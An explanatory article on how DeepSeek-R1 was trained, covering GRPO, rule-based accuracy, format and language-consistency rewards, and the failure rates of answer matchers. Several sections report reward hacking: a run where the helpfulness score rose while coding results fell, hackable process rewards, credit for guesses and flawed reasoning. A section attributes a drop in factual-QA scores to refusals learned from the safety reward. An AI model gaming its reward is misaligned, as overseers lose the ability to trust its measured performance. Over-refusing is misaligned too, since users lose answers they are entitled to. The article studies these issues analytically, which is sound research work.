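# Accuracy, format and language-consistency rewards in the training of DeepSeek-R1

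## How DeepSeek-R1 was trained and where the rewards enter

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model released in January 2025 by DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China. It writes out its reasoning before answering and does best on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics and programming. DeepSeek made the weights public, so anyone can download and run the model. The company credits the model's reasoning ability mainly to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces answers, receives a score (the reward) for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. On reasoning tasks, fixed programs computed R1's rewards, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code against tests.

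DeepSeek's two accounts of the training differ on some numbers. The first is a preprint posted in January 2025. The second is the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) by Guo, Yang and colleagues, which appeared in Nature on 17 September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is probably the first major language model to go through peer review, and the referees' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less humanlike terms and explain more about data and safety. It also became public that R1 cost US$294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model.

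The article's important additions about the rewards are in its supplementary information. It includes a curve from a training run in which the reward kept rising while the model's programming results got worse. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The supplement also describes an experiment on the reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, whereas the preprint gave only a sentence on the result. Tables of the training data show what kinds of question the rewards applied to.

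### From base model to reasoning model

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3 Base. A base model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3 Base has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It can continue a text plausibly, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to answer questions the way a user would like.

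The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. If they want the model to reason at length, somebody has to write or select examples that include a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) normally comes afterwards and doesn't need example answers to copy. The model writes its own chain of thought and answer, and is adjusted using only a score for the attempt.

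Guo and colleagues trained their first model, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. They suspected that learning from human solutions limits a model, because people tend to write down the finished argument and leave out the checking and backtracking that produced it. R1-Zero's success supports the claim that a model can learn to reason without fine-tuning, but not the stronger claim that fine-tuning does harm.

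RL works only if the base model can already get some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature article, explained why in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model makes a batch of guesses at each problem, and if all of them are wrong, there is no learning signal. DeepSeek-V3 Base guessed well enough, partly because its training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not include on purpose.

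### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that uses the scores to update the model being trained, which is called the "policy". DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, as a less computationally demanding variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then widely used for language models.

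Both algorithms need a baseline. A reward of 1 means little until one knows whether 1 is a good result for that question. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network of about the same size as the first, which estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. That costs a lot of memory. The estimate is also hard to make for long reasoning, since a chain of thought may take back on its third page what it asserted on its first. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

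$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s_r is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and correctly tagged reasoning earns another, and the model produces four answers. The first is correct and tagged (2 points), the second correct but untagged (1), the third tagged but wrong (1), and the fourth neither (0). The mean is 1. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71. The advantages are therefore about 1.41, 0, 0 and -1.41. Training raises the probability of the first answer and lowers that of the fourth, and the two in the middle exert no pull in either direction. (Dividing by three instead of four inside the standard deviation would give 1.22 in place of 1.41, with the same pattern.)

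Only differences in reward within the group count. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, each numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. This is Kambhampati's point in algebraic form, and it applies to questions that are too easy as well as too hard. It also explains why, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the wider family of methods, GRPO often runs with far more samples per question than its alternatives.

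When the reward comes only at the end, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. Kambhampati finds it strange to claim that a model trained this way learned something about the reasoning process, because a dead end inside a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Averaging over many groups weakens the objection, since a pattern that is equally common in right and wrong answers gets no net reinforcement. But a harmless detour is not penalized either, so the reward does not train the model to remove it.

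The advantage then goes into the quantity that training maximises, averaged over questions:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated it. Clipping limits how much a single update can increase the objective by moving this ratio away from 1. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises drift from a reference model. The weight β on this penalty was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

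Both formulas work with rewards r₁ to r_G from any source. *DeepSeekMath* used a neural reward model, a trained network that scores answers. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek kept the algorithm but replaced the network with rules, for reasons explained in the next section.

GRPO probably deserves less of the credit than its fame suggests. DeepSeek compared it with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a smaller model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but came close to GRPO after careful tuning of one parameter. In the supplementary information, DeepSeek therefore justifies GRPO by its lower memory use and tuning effort. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also offers a proof that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an ideal algorithm with access to the true value function, so dropping the value model loses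 little in the limit.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base. Each training question was placed in a short template with instructions to put the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another, but no advice on how to reason. Training used two equally weighted rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags.

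At each step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 scored answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million answers, and DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy and length both jumped when the limit rose, so part of the late improvement coincided with a higher token limit while the rewards stayed the same.

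The main result is on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. On the 2024 problems, R1-Zero's average accuracy with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the Nature version. In the January 2025 preprint, the final figure was 71.0%. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the Nature figure to 86.7%. Later models have passed these scores, and in March 2026 *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* called GRPO "a cornerstone for scaling reasoning capabilities".

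The starting score matters as much as the final one, because a model that solves 15.6% of problems on the first attempt will often get at least one of 16 attempts right. If all the problems were equally hard, about 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain a correct one. Difficulty varies, so the true share is lower, but there were still many correct answers to reward from the first step. The rise in the score is good evidence that rule-based rewards can turn occasional success into regular success, but much weaker evidence that they would work on a base model that never succeeds.

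In January 2025, media reports said that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest the training method is probably good enough without such examples.

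### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model had learned little about writing or answering open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 through a longer sequence of training stages, again starting from DeepSeek-V3 Base, with three intermediate checkpoints labelled Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 in the Nature article.

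| Stage | Resulting model | Rewards in use |
|---|---|---|
| RL on the base model | R1-Zero | Accuracy and format |
| Fine-tuning on cold-start data | R1 Dev1 | None |
| First RL stage | R1 Dev2 | Accuracy, format and language consistency |
| Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples | R1 Dev3 | None, though checks on correctness select the reasoning samples |
| Second RL stage | R1 | The same three on reasoning tasks; on general tasks, neural reward models for helpfulness and safety, plus format and language consistency |

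The cold-start data are a few thousand readable worked examples. To make them, DeepSeek had R1-Zero generate several solutions to each problem in a set and kept those with correct answers and a legible format. Annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, another language model rewrote the rest in the same style, and people checked the output. Fine-tuning on these examples produced Dev1, which followed instructions better than R1-Zero but was somewhat worse at reasoning.

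The first RL stage largely repeats the R1-Zero procedure, again with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It adds a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. Guo and colleagues set the clipping limit ε for this stage to 10, which is very loose. They found that lower values cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risked instability.

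DeepSeek then prepared a larger round of fine-tuning. Dev2 produced several solutions to each reasoning problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, also discarding chains of thought that mixed languages. This gave about 600,000 samples, most of them mathematics and code. For some of these problems a rule could not decide whether an answer was right, so DeepSeek-V3, the instruction-trained sibling of the base model, compared it with a reference answer. A language model therefore helped select the reasoning that Dev3 learned from, although rules had determined the reward in the earlier RL stage. About 200,000 more samples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek produced Dev3 by fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 Base, rather than Dev2, on the whole collection, so the first RL stage influenced Dev3 only through the text Dev2 had written.

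The second RL stage ran for 1,700 steps and turned Dev3 into R1. Reasoning tasks kept their rule-based rewards. No program can check whether a poem or a piece of advice is good, so DeepSeek used two neural reward models for general requests. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers which of two responses DeepSeek-V3 would prefer, and the safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, so that it would not interfere directly with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the entire response. DeepSeek added the general tasks and their preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because longer training against these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

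## Why DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks

DeepSeek allowed preference-based rewards only briefly, at the end of R1's training. On mathematics, code, science and logic it was stricter, and no neural reward model scored the answers during RL. The company gave its reasons briefly in the January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Together with its remarks there on checking answers, they form an argument with three premises:

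- When RL runs at large scale, models learn to exploit the flaws of neural reward models.
- Retraining a reward model takes additional computing resources and complicates the training pipeline.
- Many reasoning tasks have definite answers, which a fixed program can check reliably.

The conclusion that reasoning tasks should use rules also rests on an unstated assumption, that a model in training will find fewer exploitable flaws in the rules than in a neural reward model. Badly written rules can be exploited too, so evidence against neural reward models is not enough on its own to justify using rules.

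DeepSeek made a firmer claim about reward hacking in the Nature version of its paper than in the preprint. In the preprint, it wrote that neural reward models "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale RL, and it was describing only the development of R1-Zero. In the Nature version, Guo and colleagues wrote that such models "are susceptible to reward hacking" and applied the policy of avoiding them to reasoning tasks in general. The change of verb matters less than the change in evidence, since a model can be susceptible to hacking without always being hacked. DeepSeek presented the claim as its own finding in January but didn't publish a training run in which the hacking happened until September, in the Nature supplement.

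### How a learned score goes wrong

A neural reward model usually starts as a language model whose final layer developers replace, so that it outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. In the most common method, they give it pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one, and adjust it to make this quantity small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse})\big)$$

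Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 4 means that the network predicts a judge will prefer the answer to one with a score of 3, not that the answer is correct.

The reward model learns to score answers from a finite set of examples, and RL then keeps changing the answers it has to score. An answer that it scores too highly gets a positive advantage, so training makes similar answers more common, and the model being trained drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. One well-known example comes from a model trained to summarise forum posts. After light training against its reward model, it wrote an ordinary sentence about a 28-year-old who would like to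 take up gymnastics. After far heavier training, it wrote about a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees [sic]" his hobby, with a run of question marks in the middle.

GRPO can magnify small scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose that four answers to a mathematics problem are all correct. A rule gives each answer one point, so every advantage is zero. A neural reward model might score the same answers 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.95. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation about 0.019, so the advantages are about -1.07, -0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then pushes the model strongly towards whatever raised the fourth answer's score, perhaps a confident tone. DeepSeek did not make this argument, but it follows from the formula the company used. The problem also arises more often as training succeeds, because more groups then consist entirely of correct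 answers.

### What a reward model costs

DeepSeek published no figure for the resources needed to retrain a reward model, but its description of the training software gives some idea of what using one adds. According to Guo and colleagues, after the model has written its answers, a separate stage loads the reward model and the reference model into GPU memory, runs the answers through them and then unloads them. Rule-based checks don't require loading a model into GPU memory. They do take time, because a program has to be run to see whether it passes its tests, but DeepSeek hides the delay by running the checks alongside the other stages.

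A reward model that never changes therefore needs some memory and one more pass over each answer, which is modest compared with generating an answer of thousands of tokens. Retraining is a larger burden because developers have to collect fresh answers from the current model, label them, train the reward model again and check that it has improved, perhaps several times in one run. DeepSeek avoided this work for reasoning tasks, but it still built two reward models for the second RL stage, and its software had to support them. The argument about resources is thus mostly an argument against retraining, and it holds only if hacking would make a fixed reward model unreliable during the run.

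### The helpfulness model and the reward-hacking figure

The run in the Nature supplement used the helpfulness model from R1's second RL stage. For each of the model's 66,000 training pairs, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 a question and two answers and told it to act as an impartial judge. V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer and correct any mistakes. It then had to consider whether each candidate was helpful, relevant and concise.

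DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Judges often favour longer answers, so a reward model trained on unbalanced pairs could learn to reward length itself, and the model being trained with RL could then raise its score by padding. R1's final summaries, the only part of its output that the helpfulness model scored, stayed fairly short, averaging 689 tokens on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

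A reward model trained on another model's judgments tends to inherit that model's mistakes. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.0% overall and 84.3% on reasoning. Taking the majority of six votes raised the reasoning score to 89.2%. A judge that picks the worse answer in about one pair out of six is still useful for comparing ordinary answers, but training a model against it is risky, because the model will produce many thousands of answers and training will reward those that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

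Over about 700 training steps, the score from the helpfulness reward model rises, plotted on an axis from 3 to 5, while the model being trained solves fewer problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, at the first attempt. The axis for the share solved runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the loss is at most around eight percentage points. Guo and colleagues, who plot both curves, explain the decline by arguing that a reward model with systematic biases can teach a model to write answers that score well but depart from what people want, and that the damage can surface in complex reasoning.

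The run is good evidence that training against a learned score can coincide with worse reasoning. It only indirectly supports keeping neural reward models out of mathematics and code, because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model to score answers to general requests, not to determine whether a program passes its tests. A network trained specifically to recognise correct solutions might have worked better or failed in some other way.

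The curve could also have fallen without reward hacking. If the training consisted largely of general requests, the model could have become more helpful on those requests while losing some of its programming skill for lack of practice. To tell which explanation was right, DeepSeek would have had to measure helpfulness independently, for example by having people rate the answers as the reward rose. Falling ratings would mean the model was exploiting the reward model, while rising ratings would mean the drop on Codeforces was a side effect of training on other tasks. The figure includes no such measure, and no curve for a comparison run without the helpfulness reward. Guo and colleagues also do not state which model they trained or what mixture of questions they used.

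Later reviews treat the general claim as settled. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call reward hacking a "systemic vulnerability" of training on human preferences and link it to larger models and stronger optimisation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it "a pervasive failure mode". These surveys give reason to expect reward hacking with any learned reward model, but they summarise other people's results and do not test DeepSeek's decision. A direct test would train one base model twice on the same mathematics problems, once with an answer matcher and once with a network trained to predict correctness, and compare true accuracy over thousands of steps. DeepSeek included no such comparison in either account of R1.

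### What DeepSeek did before R1

A year before DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used a neural reward model to train DeepSeekMath. The reward model started from the same base model as DeepSeekMath itself, and it learned to predict whether a rule would mark an answer correct. Its predictions then served as the rewards in reinforcement learning. The roughly 144,000 RL questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The trained model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, and it improved on its fine-tuned starting point on every benchmark DeepSeek reported. Neural rewards for mathematics can therefore work, at least for a while and at modest scale.

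DeepSeek trained a neural reward model to imitate a rule it already had because the model gives graded scores, which let GRPO reinforce one correct answer more than another. DeepSeek compared this with online rejection sampling, a simpler method in which a rule selects the correct answers and training reinforces them all equally. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, GRPO with the neural reward model did better. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, while online rejection sampling ignores them, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the graded scores contributed. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek kept GRPO's penalty on wrong answers and dropped the neural reward model.

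In the same project, DeepSeek's researchers reasoned that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a model that has improved, so they trained the reward model further on new answers, with 10% of the earlier data mixed in. They ran two rounds of this and found a clear gain, most of it in the first round. The result supports the claim that a reward model becomes outdated during RL, but it also counts against giving up on reward models for that reason alone, because retraining worked.

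R1-Zero's training was a much harder setting for a neural reward model than DeepSeekMath's. DeepSeekMath's answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long, while R1-Zero's limit was 32 times that from the start, and its penalty for moving away from the reference model was far weaker. A reward model that worked on short answers from a model kept close to its reference could easily fail on long answers from a model that was freer to change. This is probably the best argument for DeepSeek's decision, but it is an inference from the training settings, and DeepSeek has not published an experiment that tests it.

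Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, use DeepSeek's publications to reconstruct how it got from DeepSeekMath to R1. In their account, DeepSeek began out of dissatisfaction with RL that depended on supervised data, which takes time to gather. It built R1-Zero to find out whether reasoning could develop without that data, and the rule-based rewards were part of this design. A neural reward model would again have required labelled answers for training, so rules suited the project even apart from the problem of reward hacking.

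When DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it already divided scoring between rules and a neural reward model, much as it later did for R1. It used rules for every question they could check, such as mathematics problems with a boxed answer or programming problems with tests, on the grounds that rules resist manipulation. The neural reward model scored the rest. It checked whether responses matched free-form reference answers, and it scored creative writing without a reference. To make reward hacking less likely, DeepSeek trained the reward model on the reasoning behind each preference as well as the verdict.

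The V3 and R1 projects overlapped, and DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to produce reasoning data for V3's training. The division of labour in V3 is therefore not clear proof that the policy came before R1, since either project could have influenced the other.

### Scoring individual steps

A process reward model is a neural reward model that scores each step of the reasoning, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished answer. Scoring each step is appealing because, if the model could identify where a proof went wrong, training could penalize that step without penalizing the correct ones.

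DeepSeek had tried this too in 2024. The process reward model scored every step in a group of answers, and the algorithm normalised the scores with their mean and standard deviation, as for outcome rewards. The advantage of a token t in answer i was then the sum of the normalised scores for all steps that ended at or after it:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\ \text{end}(j)\,\ge\,t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

A token early in the answer therefore gets credit for everything that follows. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, these step-level rewards beat outcome rewards on two benchmarks. But because the step rewards are added together, a model could hack them if restating the problem or checking trivial arithmetic earns an above-average score. Adding more such steps would then increase the total, whether or not they bring the model closer to a solution.

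DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts for R1, and Guo and colleagues give three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and people cannot label enough steps by hand. Third, they write that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional resources.

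The difficulties of defining and labelling steps apply to process reward models, not to networks that judge only the final answer. DeepSeek's own researchers noted in 2024 that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a set of step-by-step labels made by trained annotators, were wrong. Labelling is harder for long chains of thought, because a wrong step that the model later corrects may have been a useful part of the search.

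DeepSeek's "inevitably" is much stronger than the "may" it used for neural reward models elsewhere in the same preprint. In support, the company cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues on over-optimisation, where a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality first improves and then declines. Their experiments used rewards for whole answers, but it is reasonable to expect the same pattern with step scores. However, the decline sets in only after enough training, so developers can watch for it and stop in time. The paper therefore supports a warning about long training runs better than it supports a claim of inevitability.

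DeepSeek found process reward models good at choosing among several finished answers and at guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale RL their benefits were limited compared with the extra computation they required. It also said that its failures did not show such methods to be incapable of producing good reasoning models. Li and Chen point out that DeepSeek says only that the attempt took place in the "early stages" of the project, not whether it came before or after R1-Zero. It is therefore unclear whether the preprint's claim to have found reward hacking is based on this attempt or a separate one.

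DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had succeeded in the Go program AlphaGo, but the attempt failed for a related reason. The method explores many partial solutions and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepSeek had the model break its answers into parts and used a value model to estimate how promising each partial answer was. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, and limiting how far the search could extend each branch sometimes left the model stuck with a mediocre solution. An accurate value model was also hard to train, which made it hard for the model to improve from one round to the next. PPO's value model and the process reward model had the same problem of judging unfinished arguments, which fixed rules avoid by checking only the end of an answer.

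### Neural rewards in the second RL stage

DeepSeek rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks but used them briefly for general requests. Even on reasoning, Guo and colleagues consider a language model that compares a response with a reference answer to be robust against reward hacking. On general requests, R1 learned from the helpfulness and safety models only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage. Those 400 steps are about 4% of the number R1-Zero spent on rule-based rewards.

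Using a neural reward model for only a few hundred steps makes sense if it becomes unreliable after that. That may be long enough to improve tone and helpfulness, because the fine-tuned model already writes well and needs only adjustment. But R1-Zero's reasoning was still improving after 8,000 steps, so its reward had to stay accurate for much longer. Stopping early would have given up much of the gain.

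DeepSeek's results by training stage suggest that the short exposure to preference rewards did no obvious damage to programming. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent coding problems, the model before the second RL stage (Dev3) solved 81.4% of medium problems and 33.2% of hard ones. The finished R1 solved 83.5% and 34.4%, and both models solved all the easy problems. In the 700-step run, by contrast, Codeforces performance fell. However, the LiveCodeBench scores do not isolate the effect of the last 400 steps. The 1,300 steps before them may have produced a larger gain that the preference rewards partly undid. Reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards also continued to the end of the stage, which would have helped preserve the skill.

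On Chinese SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, R1 answered 63.7% correctly, compared with 68.0% for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the shortfall mainly to refusals that R1 learned in training with the safety model, and puts the score without that training at over 70%. Refusing is an easy way to avoid an unsafe label, so a loss like this is to be expected when optimising a safety score. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whether DeepSeek wanted R1 to refuse those particular questions, which the company did not say.

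## The accuracy reward and what it can check

On a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches a stored reference answer and 0 if it does not:

$$r_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the final answer matches the reference}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DeepSeek applied the same idea to code, science and logic, with a different check for each. The mathematics reward depends only on the final answer and gives no partial credit, so a solution with a mistake in its last line earns no more than a nonsensical one. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers deliberately put no constraints on the content of the reasoning.

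### The four kinds of task

Guo and colleagues give these figures for the reasoning questions, all of which are in Chinese or English:

| Task | Questions | What the model must produce | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation, for example in a box | Match with the reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A program or a corrected program | Run against tests |
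| Science | 22,000 | One of four to eight options | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Match with the reference answer |

The mathematics questions come from exams and from competitions up to the international Olympiads. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. A question that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, so there is no final answer to match, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no lines in common. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but somebody first has to translate the problem into that language. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the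 intended problem.

Most of the coding questions are algorithm problems like those on Codeforces. A program has to pass a set of hidden tests, which measure speed as well as correctness. DeepSeek also used bug-fixing problems from GitHub, in which the model receives a description of a fault, the faulty code and some tests that currently fail, and has to make all of them pass. DeepSeek does not say whether a program that passes only some of the tests earns any reward.

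Codeforces does not publish its hidden tests, and DeepSeek describes how it made its own only for the problems behind the cold-start data. It had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct submissions failed. It chose tests from the remainder that exposed known incorrect submissions. This favors tests that catch mistakes people have already made, and a model may make new ones. Small test suites can let wrong programs pass. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%.

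The science questions are 46.5% chemistry, 30.7% biology and 15.5% physics, with the rest on subjects such as medicine. The logic questions include brain-teasers from the web, which DeepSeek put in multiple-choice form, and synthetic puzzles such as ciphers and the 24 game, in which the player combines given numbers to make 24. Other synthetic questions are reasoning problems based on programming problems and their test cases.

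The published question counts don't fully agree. The table in the supplement lists 17,000 coding questions, covering both algorithms and bug fixing, while the text gives 17,000 algorithm questions "along with 8k bug fixing problems". The mismatch with the length of the R1-Zero run is larger. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions, but the four rows above add up to only 80,000. Perhaps R1-Zero trained on a larger set than the one in the table.

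### How a matcher reaches its verdict

A program that checks a mathematical answer has to extract the answer from the response, parse it, and compare the result with the reference answer. DeepSeek says little about the program it used for this during RL. For the cold-start data, it used SymPy, an open-source algebra library, to parse and compare answers.

Each step of the check can fail. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists errors by an older matcher that scored models for a public ranking. The matcher looked for the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When a model instead ended with a sentence saying that somebody had 5 cars, with the 5 in a box, the matcher extracted nothing and marked the answer wrong. DeepSeek's instructions require the model to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so a right answer written elsewhere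 would presumably earn nothing. Strictness is useful because if a match anywhere in the response counted, a model could list several candidates and collect the reward for whichever was right.

If the reference answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a matcher that compares text will reject the answer. One that parses both and evaluates them numerically can accept it. The old leaderboard matcher did not evaluate answers numerically, and it rejected 7√0.5 when the reference was 7√(1/2). No finite decimal equals 1/3, so a matcher needs a tolerance to accept a decimal answer for it. CAMEL-AI's *MathVerifier*, a checker built on Hugging Face's library, rounds to six decimal places by default, so it should accept 0.333333 and reject 0.33. Too much tolerance can make a matcher accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000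 or more, as would happen if it allowed an error of one part in 10,000.

Matching is also difficult when an answer has several parts. The equation (x + 8)⁴ = (2x + 16)² has the solutions −6, −8 and −10, which a model may list in any order, but the points (1, 2) and (2, 1) are different. The matcher has to infer from brackets and commas whether an answer is a set or a point, and neither textbooks nor models use those marks consistently. A matcher can accept 18.8 for 18.8° by discarding the degree sign, but if it discards every unit, it will also accept 5 metres where the reference is 5 centimetres.

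Hugging Face built its Math-Verify library to fix the old matcher's failures, and researchers also use it to compute rewards in RL. Which answers it accepts depends heavily on its settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests four matcher configurations on pairs of answers certified to be mathematically equivalent. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs. For boxed answers, trailing units and percent signs, acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 100% on identical inputs. A model in training probably uses a narrower range of notation than this test did, so the disagreement over real answers should be smaller. Still, two laboratories that report an accuracy reward based on the same library could be rewarding different answers.

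### Guesses and flawed reasoning

Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, so a correct guess earns the reward. A random guess on a science question is right 25% of the time with four options and 12.5% of the time with eight. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 000 to 999, so a random guess there has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

GRPO gives lucky guesses a lot of weight. Suppose the model guesses on all 16 attempts at a four-option question and gets four right. If only the accuracy reward counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct guess has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to choose the correct option when it sees that question again, but does little for its reasoning, because good and bad arguments earn the reward equally often when the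 last step is a guess. However, a model that can rule out two options will be right half the time, and it is reasonable to reward that partial knowledge.

DeepSeek accepted that a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice question, in return for a check that rarely fails. Free-form science answers are hard to match against a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of these misses.

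A model can also reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and earn the full reward. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64, for example, gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Such methods usually fail on other questions, so training should discourage them over time. Shortcuts that usually work are a more serious problem. On a competition problem, a model can compute the first few cases, spot a pattern and state the general formula without proving it. The formula will often be right, and it then earns the same reward as a complete argument. Because the training data left out proofs, the model would not be penalised for the missing proof on any mathematics question.

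Gupta and Joshi count a correct answer reached through flawed steps as a false positive only if the reward's designer wanted valid reasoning, and they give no figure for how often such answers occur. When DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to judge answers for the larger round of fine-tuning, its example prompt required both the reasoning and the conclusion to agree with the reference. A judge can apply that standard only if the reference contains some reasoning, and the accuracy reward in RL did not check reasoning in this way.

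### How often matchers reject correct answers

Hugging Face measured the effect of bad answer matching on evaluation, not on training. In February 2025 it used Math-Verify to re-score all 3,751 models that developers had submitted to its leaderboard, on 1,324 of the hardest problems from the MATH set. The models gained 61 solved problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points, and a few gained almost 90 points on the algebra subsets. Scores for DeepSeek's models nearly tripled because the old matcher could not extract the boxed answers they usually gave. The old matcher was unusually rigid, so these results are better evidence of how wrong a ranking can be than of the error rate of a carefully built RL reward.

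In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Prime Verifier, a rule-based matcher widely used for RL. They had a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier marked 226,000 boxed answers as wrong. Two language models then re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, which the researchers counted as false negatives. When the researchers checked 200 of the false negatives by hand, they disagreed with the models only once.

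The abstract of *TinyV* misleadingly presents the figure as over 38% of the model's responses. There were more than a million responses in all, so under 9% were false negatives. If most of the answers that Prime Verifier accepted were right, it rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for a rule-based checker on a standard set of 500 MATH problems, with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

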